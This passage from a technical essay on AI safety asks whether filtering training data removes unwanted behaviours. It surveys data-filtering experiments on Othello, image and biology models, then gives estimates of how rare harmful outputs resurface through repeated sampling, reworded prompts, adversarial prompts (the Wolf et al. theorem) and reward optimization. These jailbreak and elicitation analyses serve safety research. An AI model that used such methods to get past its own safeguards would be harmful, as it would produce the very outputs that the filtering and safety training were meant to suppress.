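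A record in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Ten records hold about 10,000 tokens, and many people post more than that online in a few months. The training program could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the copies count as separate records. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly warns that when a method protects single prompts, a person who contributes k prompts has only the group guarantee, which weakens as k grows. To directly limit the effect of deleting all of a person's data, a developer would need to treat each person's entire output as one record.

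Large language models are rarely trained with any such guarantee. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained privately from the start, with only one billion parameters. Its developers estimate that it is about as useful as nonprivate models from roughly five years earlier. On a test of trivia questions it scored 11%, against 40% for a nonprivate Gemma model of the same size. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the loss of quality gets worse as models and datasets grow.

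The noise prevents copying. In a test of about a million training samples, VaultGemma reproduced none of them. But a habit that thousands of authors share doesn't depend on any single record, so a private model can still learn it.

For ordinary training no ε is known, so there is no proven lower bound on a behavior's probability after training records are deleted. Deleting even a handful of records could in principle change that probability by any factor, so the change has to be measured experimentally.

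## Experiments that trained models without the unwanted data

Several groups of researchers have removed some of the training data, trained a model from scratch on the rest and tested it for the missing behavior. The experiments below removed games, images, documents or single tokens based on their content, not on who produced them. Deleting only the worst demonstrators would usually leave more examples of the behavior in the data than these filters did, because the filters were meant to catch every example.

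### A board game with one opening removed

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A player must place each disc on an empty tile so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The rules determine which moves are legal in any position, so anyone can compute the exact support of random legal play, which is impossible for human text.

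Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next tile from the list of previous tiles, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers tested it at every step of games it had not seen, and its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

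In Othello, Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Li and colleagues made a second training set, also of 20 million games, with no games that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The model trained on it chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and every error fell in those games, the error rate there would be 0.08%. Games that open with C5 have zero probability in the filtered population, but the model continues them almost as reliably as the games it trained on.

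The model's vocabulary is the 60 playable tiles, with no marker for the start of a game, so the model apparently always receives the opening move as input and never chooses it. The experiment therefore measures what a model does when someone places it in a context that was removed from its training data, as a user can do to a language model by typing a prompt, rather than how often a model would open with C5 by itself. A model that chose its own openings would probably choose C5 very rarely after training on 20 million games without it.

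The deleted quarter is also easy to reconstruct. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, so every deleted game has a rotated or reflected version among the remaining games. C5 still appears as a later move in almost all of the remaining games. Li and colleagues point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the truncated training set may still include some of the positions in the test games.

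Their error rate is a poor measure of off-support mass because it is based only on the most probable move. Suppose ten moves are legal, and the model gives each of them 9% and spreads the other 10% thinly over illegal tiles. The most probable move is then legal, but a program that samples from the model's probabilities would choose an illegal move one time in ten.

### Later Othello experiments

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the basic experiment on seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, without removing any opening. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate on the next move was below 0.1%. The rates were 7.6% to 16.6% with 2 million games and 23.7% to 41.5% with 20,000. Othello-GPT's success in the missing quarter therefore probably depended on training with 20 million other games, and a smaller model or one trained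 on fewer games might have done much worse there.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. Even with the full data, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, so single-step error rates understate how often longer outputs contain errors.

People who play to win avoid most of the positions that random players eventually reach. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 110,000 championship games, and its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time on other championship games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes a GPT model that was trained on games people played to win and then tested on random legal games. After 15 random moves, the model's 16th move was legal 88% of the time. No player in its training data made an illegal move, so the other 12% of its moves were outside the support of that data, and they occurred in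 positions that those players rarely reached.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why removing an opening had so little effect. They tried to predict the activity of each neuron in Othello-GPT with a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees closely matched 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the probability of the legal move fell by 6.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points when the same move was legal because of a different pattern.

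A rule about three discs on a diagonal holds for any opening, so a model that has learned it from three quarters of the games can apply it to the rest. Singh and colleagues did not train a model with games removed, so this connection is an inference. In addition, more than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit any short rule.

### Image models trained on 0% to 9.6% unsafe pictures

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model many times, changing only its data. They started with 7.94 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, a program that classifies images by safety, marked 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe in categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers trained one model without those 96,000 images. For two others, they added copies of the unsafe images until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the data.

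Each model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning likely to elicit unsafe images. The table gives the share of images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
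| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

LlavaGuard labels nothing in the filtered population unsafe, so a model that imitated that population perfectly would have an unsafe rate of zero. All of the model's 16.6% unsafe rate is therefore probability mass outside the support, at least by LlavaGuard's labels.

The figures for all prompts depend on the choice to make nine in ten prompts adversarial. If ordinary users sent one adversarial prompt in a thousand, removing the 1.2% of images that were unsafe would lower the overall rate by less than 0.005 percentage points. The differences among the harmless prompts are no larger than the classifier's noise, so a developer who tested only harmless prompts would see no effect from filtering.

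In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering lowered the adversarial rate from 22.8% with the original corpus to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. They report a reduction of about 35% because they compare the filtered result with 28.2%, the rate with data they had enriched to 5%.

They also tested whether the number of unsafe images matters or only their share. The same 96,000 unsafe images gave a rate of 26.2% among one million images and 20.6% among eight million. One million images with the original share of 1.2%, or about 12,000 unsafe images, gave 21.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 20.6%. The rate therefore depended on the share rather than the number, although 100,000 images with the same share gave a higher rate of 23.5%, perhaps because so small a set lacks variety.

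Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a higher share of unsafe images also meant more exposure to them. To separate the two, the researchers trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, and its rate went from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share to 1.2% at the original training length added 1.6 points. A second full training run gave rates within 0.4 points of the first. A model three times as large had a rate of 16.3% without unsafe images and 19.7% with a 1.2% share.

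The importance of the share agrees with the arithmetic of deletion, in which people count by how much of the text they supply.

### Why the unsafe rate did not reach zero

One possible explanation is that the filter, LlavaGuard, may have missed some unsafe images. At least two of three other classifiers labeled 1.0% of the remaining images unsafe, which is about 78,000 images, compared with the 96,000 that LlavaGuard removed. Since those 96,000 had raised the unsafe rate by four points, the missed images might account for about three points.

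Friedrich and colleagues then admitted an image only if all four classifiers classified it as safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data. The rate fell three points, to 13.6%. The gap between the two filters was 1.5 points when they were compared on sets of 769,000 images each. Missed images can therefore explain the remaining 13.6% only if all four classifiers miss the same kinds of unsafe images.

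The training images could also have caused the problem, because other image generators had made all of them. When the researchers trained instead on 1.49 million real images from the web that LlavaGuard classified as safe, the rate rose to 23.1%.

The text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator, may also be a source of unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues used an encoder that others had already trained and kept it frozen, so their filter did not apply to the encoder's training text. Even the model trained on 0% unsafe images therefore had a component that had probably been trained on a good deal of text about violence and nudity. They repeated the training with two other encoders. CLIP is a widely used network trained on images and their captions, and SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers trained further to unlearn unsafe content.

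| Text encoder | 0% unsafe images | 1.2% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Switching from CLIP to SafeCLIP lowered the rate by 5.1 points on the filtered data, more than filtering the images did with any encoder. Filtering lowered the rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points in each of the three rows.

The encoder probably does not explain the whole remainder, though. Friedrich and colleagues removed a direction in the default encoder's output that was associated with unsafe prompts, and the unsafe rate was 16.8%, compared with 15.6% without the change. They conclude that the image generator itself combines harmless things into unsafe pictures, much as convolutional diffusion models assemble new images from familiar patches. They inferred this by elimination and did not observe it directly. They also did not train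 an encoder on filtered text, which would most directly test how much the encoder contributes.

The unsafe rates also depend on which classifier judges the images. For the model trained on 0% unsafe images, the four classifiers gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3% on the same outputs. All four gave this model a lower rate than the models trained on 1.2% and 5%, so the ordering is fairly secure, but this model's unsafe rate is uncertain by a factor of about two. Classifiers probably also wrongly flag more images from adversarial prompts than from harmless ones, since a prompt about a stabbing may yield a picture of a man holding a kitchen knife.

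### Harmless training data that raised the rate

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did this with a small set of attractive real images that all four classifiers called safe. The unsafe rate went up in every model. It rose most in the model that had never trained on an image marked unsafe, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before the extra training. In the models trained on unsafe images at the same scale, it rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the models trained with 0% and 9.6% unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

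The researchers suggest that the new images made the model's pictures more realistic, and that more realistic pictures trigger the classifiers more often. If so, the model became better at drawing whatever the prompt asked for, without learning anything unsafe from the new data.

Dixit's experiment with software agents found a similar effect for text, where training on even the records without hostile steps made the model leak more often. So data that never depict a behavior can make it more common, and a developer cannot tell from the data's content alone how it will change the model. Both results come from further training of an existing model, which may bring out abilities the model already had, so they are weaker evidence about models trained from scratch.

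### Language models that never learned a subject

Filtering has worked much better at keeping a language model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and their strictest filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version ran the documents flagged in the final stage through a classifier, which kept many of them.

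The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests are easy to game, and on this one always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a further test, the models scored each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated knowledge.

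To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within several hundred steps. Further training on encyclopedia articles, which contain little of this biology, did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of it. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a protection that disrupts a trained model's internal response to harmful text.

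Further training on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge in the language model, but it raised the image models' rate of unsafe output above that of the unfiltered model. A likely reason is that the language model had no facts to recover, while the image models could already draw most of the elements of an unsafe picture.

The filtered models could still use the facts removed from their training data when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstract, and the two methods worked better together, but no combination held up when the models were trained further and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt.

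O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data, expecting the false statements to outweigh the true ones. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess some answers from clues in the questions.

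These models are small, were not trained as chatbots and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They argue that an attacker would find it harder to collect good data than to run the training.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford used a filter that can filter out individual medical tokens, so the model can still train on the rest of a news report that mentions a disease. They either left the medical tokens in place but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

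They measured the effect by estimating how much less training computation would make an unfiltered model predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30, and replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one generated the text "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

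The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it appears, because it seems to rely on extending the trend of the unfiltered models well below the smallest one. The models in the experiment had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Under the usual rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size, the largest took about 870 times as much computation as the smallest. The ranking of the methods does not depend on this extrapolation, and neither does the finding that filtering grew more effective as the models got larger.

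Token filtering works better than document filtering partly because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from a few French phrases in its English training documents. A model could likewise learn from a threat quoted in a newspaper article.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, its effect fell sharply with the first few extra errors and more slowly after that. Their best filter already disagreed with the reference labels for 11% of tokens. A less accurate filter can still work if it deletes aggressively and the model is large enough to learn the wanted material from what remains, but the model then loses some harmless knowledge. A developer who wants to delete text by the worst people would face a similar choice between missing some of it and deleting text by innocent authors.

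Like O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford trained their models further on the missing subject to see how easily the knowledge returned. A model trained with the medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as many tokens of this training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, a standard unlearning method.

### Filtering toxic text

Results for toxic and generally harmful text are much weaker. In a 2025 study of safety pretraining, Maini and colleagues trained models with fewer than two billion parameters on data filtered to remove such content. O'Brien and colleagues report that after safety training these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data, and that another group found the same. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the models from Maini's group themselves, the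 filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered ones, and examples of bad behavior in the prompt could get past their safeguards.

Maini and colleagues suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful behavior to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies only to tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. They also speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them permanently.

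Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Medical words were unfamiliar to it, so it only had to learn to refuse questions containing unfamiliar words. Toxic text doesn't provide this signal because it consists mostly of ordinary words combined in offensive ways. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

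Rathi and Radford guess that their results extend to a model's tendencies, for example to removing stories in which an AI system turns against people. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for toxic text.

### Knowledge, tendencies and what the remaining data imply

The image experiment partly tests the distinction, because one filter removed several kinds of material from the same data. In Friedrich and colleagues' models, the frequency of unsafe outputs showing nudity or sexual content closely followed the share of unsafe images in training, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven models. The frequency of outputs involving hate or self-harm was not significantly correlated with that share. This fits the explanation, since a model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but whether a scene is humiliating depends on how familiar things are arranged.

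Weapons don't fit well with the idea that filtering removes detailed visual knowledge. They made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original corpus but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those images added to the unsafe rate. Filtering should have removed the knowledge of what a rifle looks like. It may have failed because rifles also appear in images that LlavaGuard classifies as safe, such as photographs of soldiers on parade. If so, the effect of filtering depended on whether the remaining images supplied the same knowledge.

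Filtering training data doesn't always remove exact knowledge. Deleting every game that opened with C5 hardly affected Othello-GPT's knowledge of which moves are legal after C5, because the other games teach the same rules. A model can work out these moves, as it can with arithmetic, but the mutations of a particular virus are more like arbitrary facts that it has to see in training.

It is therefore probably better to ask whether the remaining data imply a deleted behavior. Filtering removes knowledge well when few documents contain it and the others don't imply it, but it removes tendencies poorly because their components appear in many harmless texts. The threat to tell a late borrower's boss, for example, needs only a deadline, a conditional sentence and the idea that people fear their employers, all of which are common in novels and ordinary letters. Deleting blackmailers' writing would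 probably remove a rare technique that only they wrote down, but not this threat.

This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Researchers tested the language models trained without biology and medicine mostly on factual questions, but tested those trained without toxic text by trying to make them misbehave. The models also differ in size. Some of the difference in results could come from less accurate filtering of toxic text, since a subject such as medicine is easier to recognize in text than an attitude. A fairer test would remove a subject and a tendency from the same corpus with equally accurate filters, then try equally hard to recover each.

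## How small probabilities become events: repetition, prompting and optimization

How easily a behavior filtered out of the training data returns depends on how much probability the model still gives it and on how someone uses the model. Suppose filtering lowers the probability of a threat from one in a million replies to one in 100 million. If many people use the model, they will see about one hundredth as many threats. If one person writes a prompt to bring out a threat, they may be able to make up for the cut by adding less than a sentence. If a developer trains the model further on a reward that threats happen to earn, the cut may make little difference.

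### Repetition

Suppose each reply contains a threat with probability p, independently of the others. One reply is free of threats with probability 1 − p, and n replies are all free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one threat is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. A million replies at p = 10⁻⁶ give a 63% chance of at least one threat, and a million at p = 10⁻⁸ give about 1%. The cut protects a service of this size well. A service that sends a billion replies should expect 1,000 threats before the cut and 10 after it, and even after the cut its chance of sending none is about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of sending none, p would have to be about 10⁻¹¹.

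Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on five safety-trained models. They used 313 harmful questions from a public benchmark, none of which contained a trick for getting around the models' training. They first generated one reply to each question by choosing the most probable token at every step, then drew 10,000 random replies to each. Another model scored every reply for harm from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful reply.

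| Model | One reply, most probable tokens | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more replies per question, the number of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once rose from about 5 to about 232. With few replies per question, it looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 replies it answered more questions harmfully.

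Two features of the experiment probably inflate the gap between the columns. The single reply always used the most probable tokens, so the gap reflects the change in decoding rule as well as the effect of repetition. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated replies, so a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions. Given the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the error rate on that model's replies was probably below about 1 in 50,000, but the judge may be less accurate on other models' replies.

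### Estimating rates too low to observe

A behavior with probability 10⁻⁸ would almost never appear in 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws replies from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. If a harmful reply has probability 10⁻² in the less safe version and 10⁻⁶ in the real model, each appearance counts as 10⁻⁴ of a harmful reply. The sum of these weights divided by the number of sampled replies estimates the real model's rate. The method's estimates generally agreed with brute-force counts but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴, although 500 replies from the real model would usually contain no harmful one.

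The unsafe version must give positive probability to every reply the real model can give. Softmax ensures this, but a reply that is much rarer in the unsafe version than in the real model gets a very large weight when it does appear, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two models' token probabilities. Their brute-force counts can confirm only rates above roughly 10⁻⁴, so they can't check an estimate of 10⁻⁷, which depends on the method being accurate.

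Physicists have long studied events too rare to appear in an ordinary simulation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts physicists' techniques to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. The method multiplies the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is its reading difficulty, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Changing λ makes unusually hard or easy texts common. To sample from this new distribution, a program repeatedly cuts the current text, writes a new ending and decides at random whether to keep it, with odds that depend on φ. Combining samples for several values of λ then gives the probability of hard texts in the original model. Dorman and colleagues chose reading difficulty because a simple formula measures it, so their demonstration doesn't show how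 well the method would work with a fallible judge of harm.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* considers a model that always picks its most probable token, so the only randomness is in its inputs. The researchers chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and found the true values by running transformers of one to four layers on about 4.3 billion inputs each. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that produce the chosen token. Another method avoids this search. It splits the network's final internal vector into two parts and treats them as independent, then pairs every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

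### Different wordings of one question

The formula for repetition uses a single p, but p can vary greatly between two wordings of the same question. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions and estimated the rate of harmful replies to each paraphrase. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase, about 200,000 times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate on the same question rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. The researchers confirmed the pattern by ordinary sampling from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, which produced harmful replies within a few samples.

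When rates differ this much between wordings, a hundredfold cut for most wordings can lower the average rate by much less. Suppose a reply is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶ for most wordings, but one user in 100,000 happens to use a wording with a rate of 0.19. The average rate is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. If filtering cuts the rate to 10⁻⁸ for most wordings but leaves the 0.19 rate unchanged, the average falls only by about a third, to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

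Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst question in a larger set. If a share F of questions have a harm rate of at most τ, the chance that n new questions include at least one above τ is 1 − Fⁿ, the same formula as for repetition. For example, if one question in 1,000 has a harm rate above τ, there is a 99% chance that a set of 5,000 includes one. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and reliably predicted the worst rates among the other 70%. Both groups were paraphrases of the same 309 questions, so the worst rates among real users' questions may be harder to predict.

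Lowering an already small probability by a further factor of 100 is also hard. Developers usually reduce bad replies with reinforcement learning, which samples replies from the model and makes those with a high reward more likely. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that this training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when that reply is sampled. In 100,000 sampled replies, a threat with probability 10⁻⁴ appears about ten times, while one with probability 10⁻⁶ probably doesn't appear at all. If the rarer threat isn't sampled, its probability falls only through generalization from similar replies or because other replies gain probability.

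Zhao and colleagues train a second model to produce the low-reward replies that the main model is still most likely to give, then train the main model to give them less often. They report a better balance between average reward and the rate of bad replies than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update takes about twice as much computation, so they gave their method half as many updates in the comparison.

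### Prompting as evidence

A prompt can change a model's behavior because each sentence in it is evidence about what kind of text is under way. Suppose the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of P₋ after a prompt s are

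α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If each sentence is e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, it adds β nats to the log odds of P₋ over P₊. The odds start at about α, so they become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. Making α a hundred times smaller increases that number by ln(100)/β, or about 4.6/β.

The table gives the weight of P₋ when every sentence is worth exactly 5 nats.

| Sentences in the prompt | α = 10⁻⁶ | α = 10⁻⁸ |
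|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 77% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

With two sentences, the hundredfold cut still makes the bad component about 100 times less likely. By five sentences its effect has almost disappeared.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score the behavior in every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions.

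- The weight α is above zero.
- P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.
- However much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence adds more than β nats of evidence on average.

For any ε > 0, there is then a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences for α = 10⁻⁶ and 4.4 for α = 10⁻⁸. The lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may work.

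Common safeguards lengthen the prompt a user needs but don't stop it from working. If the developer places well-behaved text before the user's prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to outweigh them. A developer can also sample n replies and send only the best-behaved one, which adds ln(n)/β sentences to the required prompt. Choosing among 100 replies adds as much length as cutting α by a factor of 100.

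### Which models the prompting theorem covers

The theorem requires a whole component Q to have positive weight α in P, which is a stricter condition than the positive probability that a softmax model gives every string. P contains Q with weight α exactly when P(y) is at least αQ(y) for every string y, because what remains after subtracting αQ can then be rescaled into a distribution. The largest value of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) over all strings, called the max divergence, must therefore be at most ln(1/α).

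A model that ignores its context and writes every token independently can give every string positive probability. But as a text typical of Q gets longer, the model's probability for it shrinks toward zero relative to Q's, so α is zero. No prompt changes this model's behavior. Wolf and colleagues state in their summary that prompts can bring out any behavior that has a finite probability, but their theorem covers only behaviors that belong to a component with positive α.

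Wolf and colleagues found signs of the predicted pattern in Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model. They trained a copy of it to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for P₋, and gave both models increasingly long adversarial prompts. The original model's distribution moved toward the copy's, and its answers turned bad after about three sentences. A standard aligning instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the two behaviors they studied, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. At those values of β, reducing α a hundredfold lengthens the adversarial prompt needed by between a quarter of a sentence and one sentence. The estimates of α and β are rough, and the copy is only a proxy because nobody can extract the actual components of a trained model.

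The theorem requires P₋ to produce bad behavior after every prompt, which excludes many real people. Half of Carl's messages are ordinary reminders, so if reminders score +1 and threats −1, his average is zero and the theorem doesn't apply to him. A blackmailer in a novel may fit the condition better, and that character stays in the data when the developer deletes Carl.

The theorem also assumes that a prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on length could protect a model in principle, but it would have to be strict. With β = 5, a limit of two sentences would hold the bad component to 0.02% when α is 10⁻⁸. For a limit of 1,000 sentences to have a similar effect, α would have to be below about e^(−5000).

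Safety training may shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model, and conjectured that training made bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior. If α falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ while β rises from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed for even odds of bad behavior falls from about 14 to about 4.

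### The cost of an event in nats

Optimization changes the model's distribution directly, so it needs no prompt. Developers who use reinforcement learning often limit the change by penalizing or capping the KL divergence KL(new model ‖ base model).

Let E be an event, such as a threatening reply, with probability p under the base model. A new model that produces only outputs in E, in their original proportions, gives each of them 1/p times its old probability. Its KL divergence from the base model, which is the average log ratio of new to old probability, is therefore ln(1/p). Making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, and making a one-in-100-million event certain requires 18.4.

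Raising the event's probability to some value r below one costs less. The minimum is

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

The new model reaches this minimum by multiplying the probabilities of all outputs in E by one factor and those of all other outputs by another. Setting the expression equal to a budget gives the highest probability the event can reach within that budget.

| KL budget | Starting at 10⁻⁶ | Starting at 10⁻⁸ |
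|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 30% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 58% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 100% |

Cutting p a hundredfold has little effect on r because KL divergence is an average. The event adds about ln(1/p) only in the fraction r of cases where the new model produces it, so r is roughly the KL budget divided by ln(1/p). The cut raises ln(1/p) by a third, from 13.8 to 18.4, which lowers r by about a quarter.

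Many developers use a penalty instead of a fixed budget. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best possible policy when the objective is the average reward minus c times the KL divergence. It gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(R(y)/c)

where π₀ is the base model and R is the reward. This has the same form as the tilted distribution that Dorman and colleagues use to measure rare texts.

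Suppose threats earn a reward 1 higher than all other replies. With c = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of a threat by e²⁰, the same factor as four sentences worth 5 nats each in the prompting example. A probability of 10⁻⁶ then becomes 99.8%, and one of 10⁻⁸ becomes 83%. With c = 0.1, the factor is only e¹⁰, and the same probabilities become 2.2% and 0.02%. Reducing the initial probability a hundredfold therefore reduces the final probability about a hundredfold under the stronger penalty (c = 0.1), but by less than a fifth under the weaker one. A reply with probability exactly zero stays at zero in both cases.

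These figures describe what an optimizer could reach, but actual training may not find it. A threat with probability 10⁻⁸ per reply has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten million sampled replies, and training can't reward a reply it never samples. Training can still approach a rare behavior in stages, since a slightly more menacing reply may earn a little more reward and make an even more menacing one more likely.

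### Milder forms of optimization

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each output has probability p of being in an event E, the kept output is in E with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n outputs is in E. This is at most n × p. With n = 400, that bound is 0.04% for a one-in-a-million event and 0.0004% for a one-in-100-million event, so reducing p by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by the same factor.

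Jessica Taylor proposed another mild optimizer, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the base model's outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base model's probability mass. Rescaling multiplies each probability in that fraction by 1/q, so an event with probability p under the base model has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. With q = 1%, a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 10,000.

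Best-of-n sampling and quantilization can have as large a KL divergence from the base model as an optimizer that does far more damage. If no two outputs tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.0 nats for n = 400. A quantilizer with q = 0.67% also has a KL divergence of 5 nats.

| Optimizer with a KL divergence of about 5 nats | Starting at 10⁻⁶ | Starting at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
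| Limited only by the KL budget | 41% | 30% |
| Best of 400 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.67% | 0.015% | 0.00015% |

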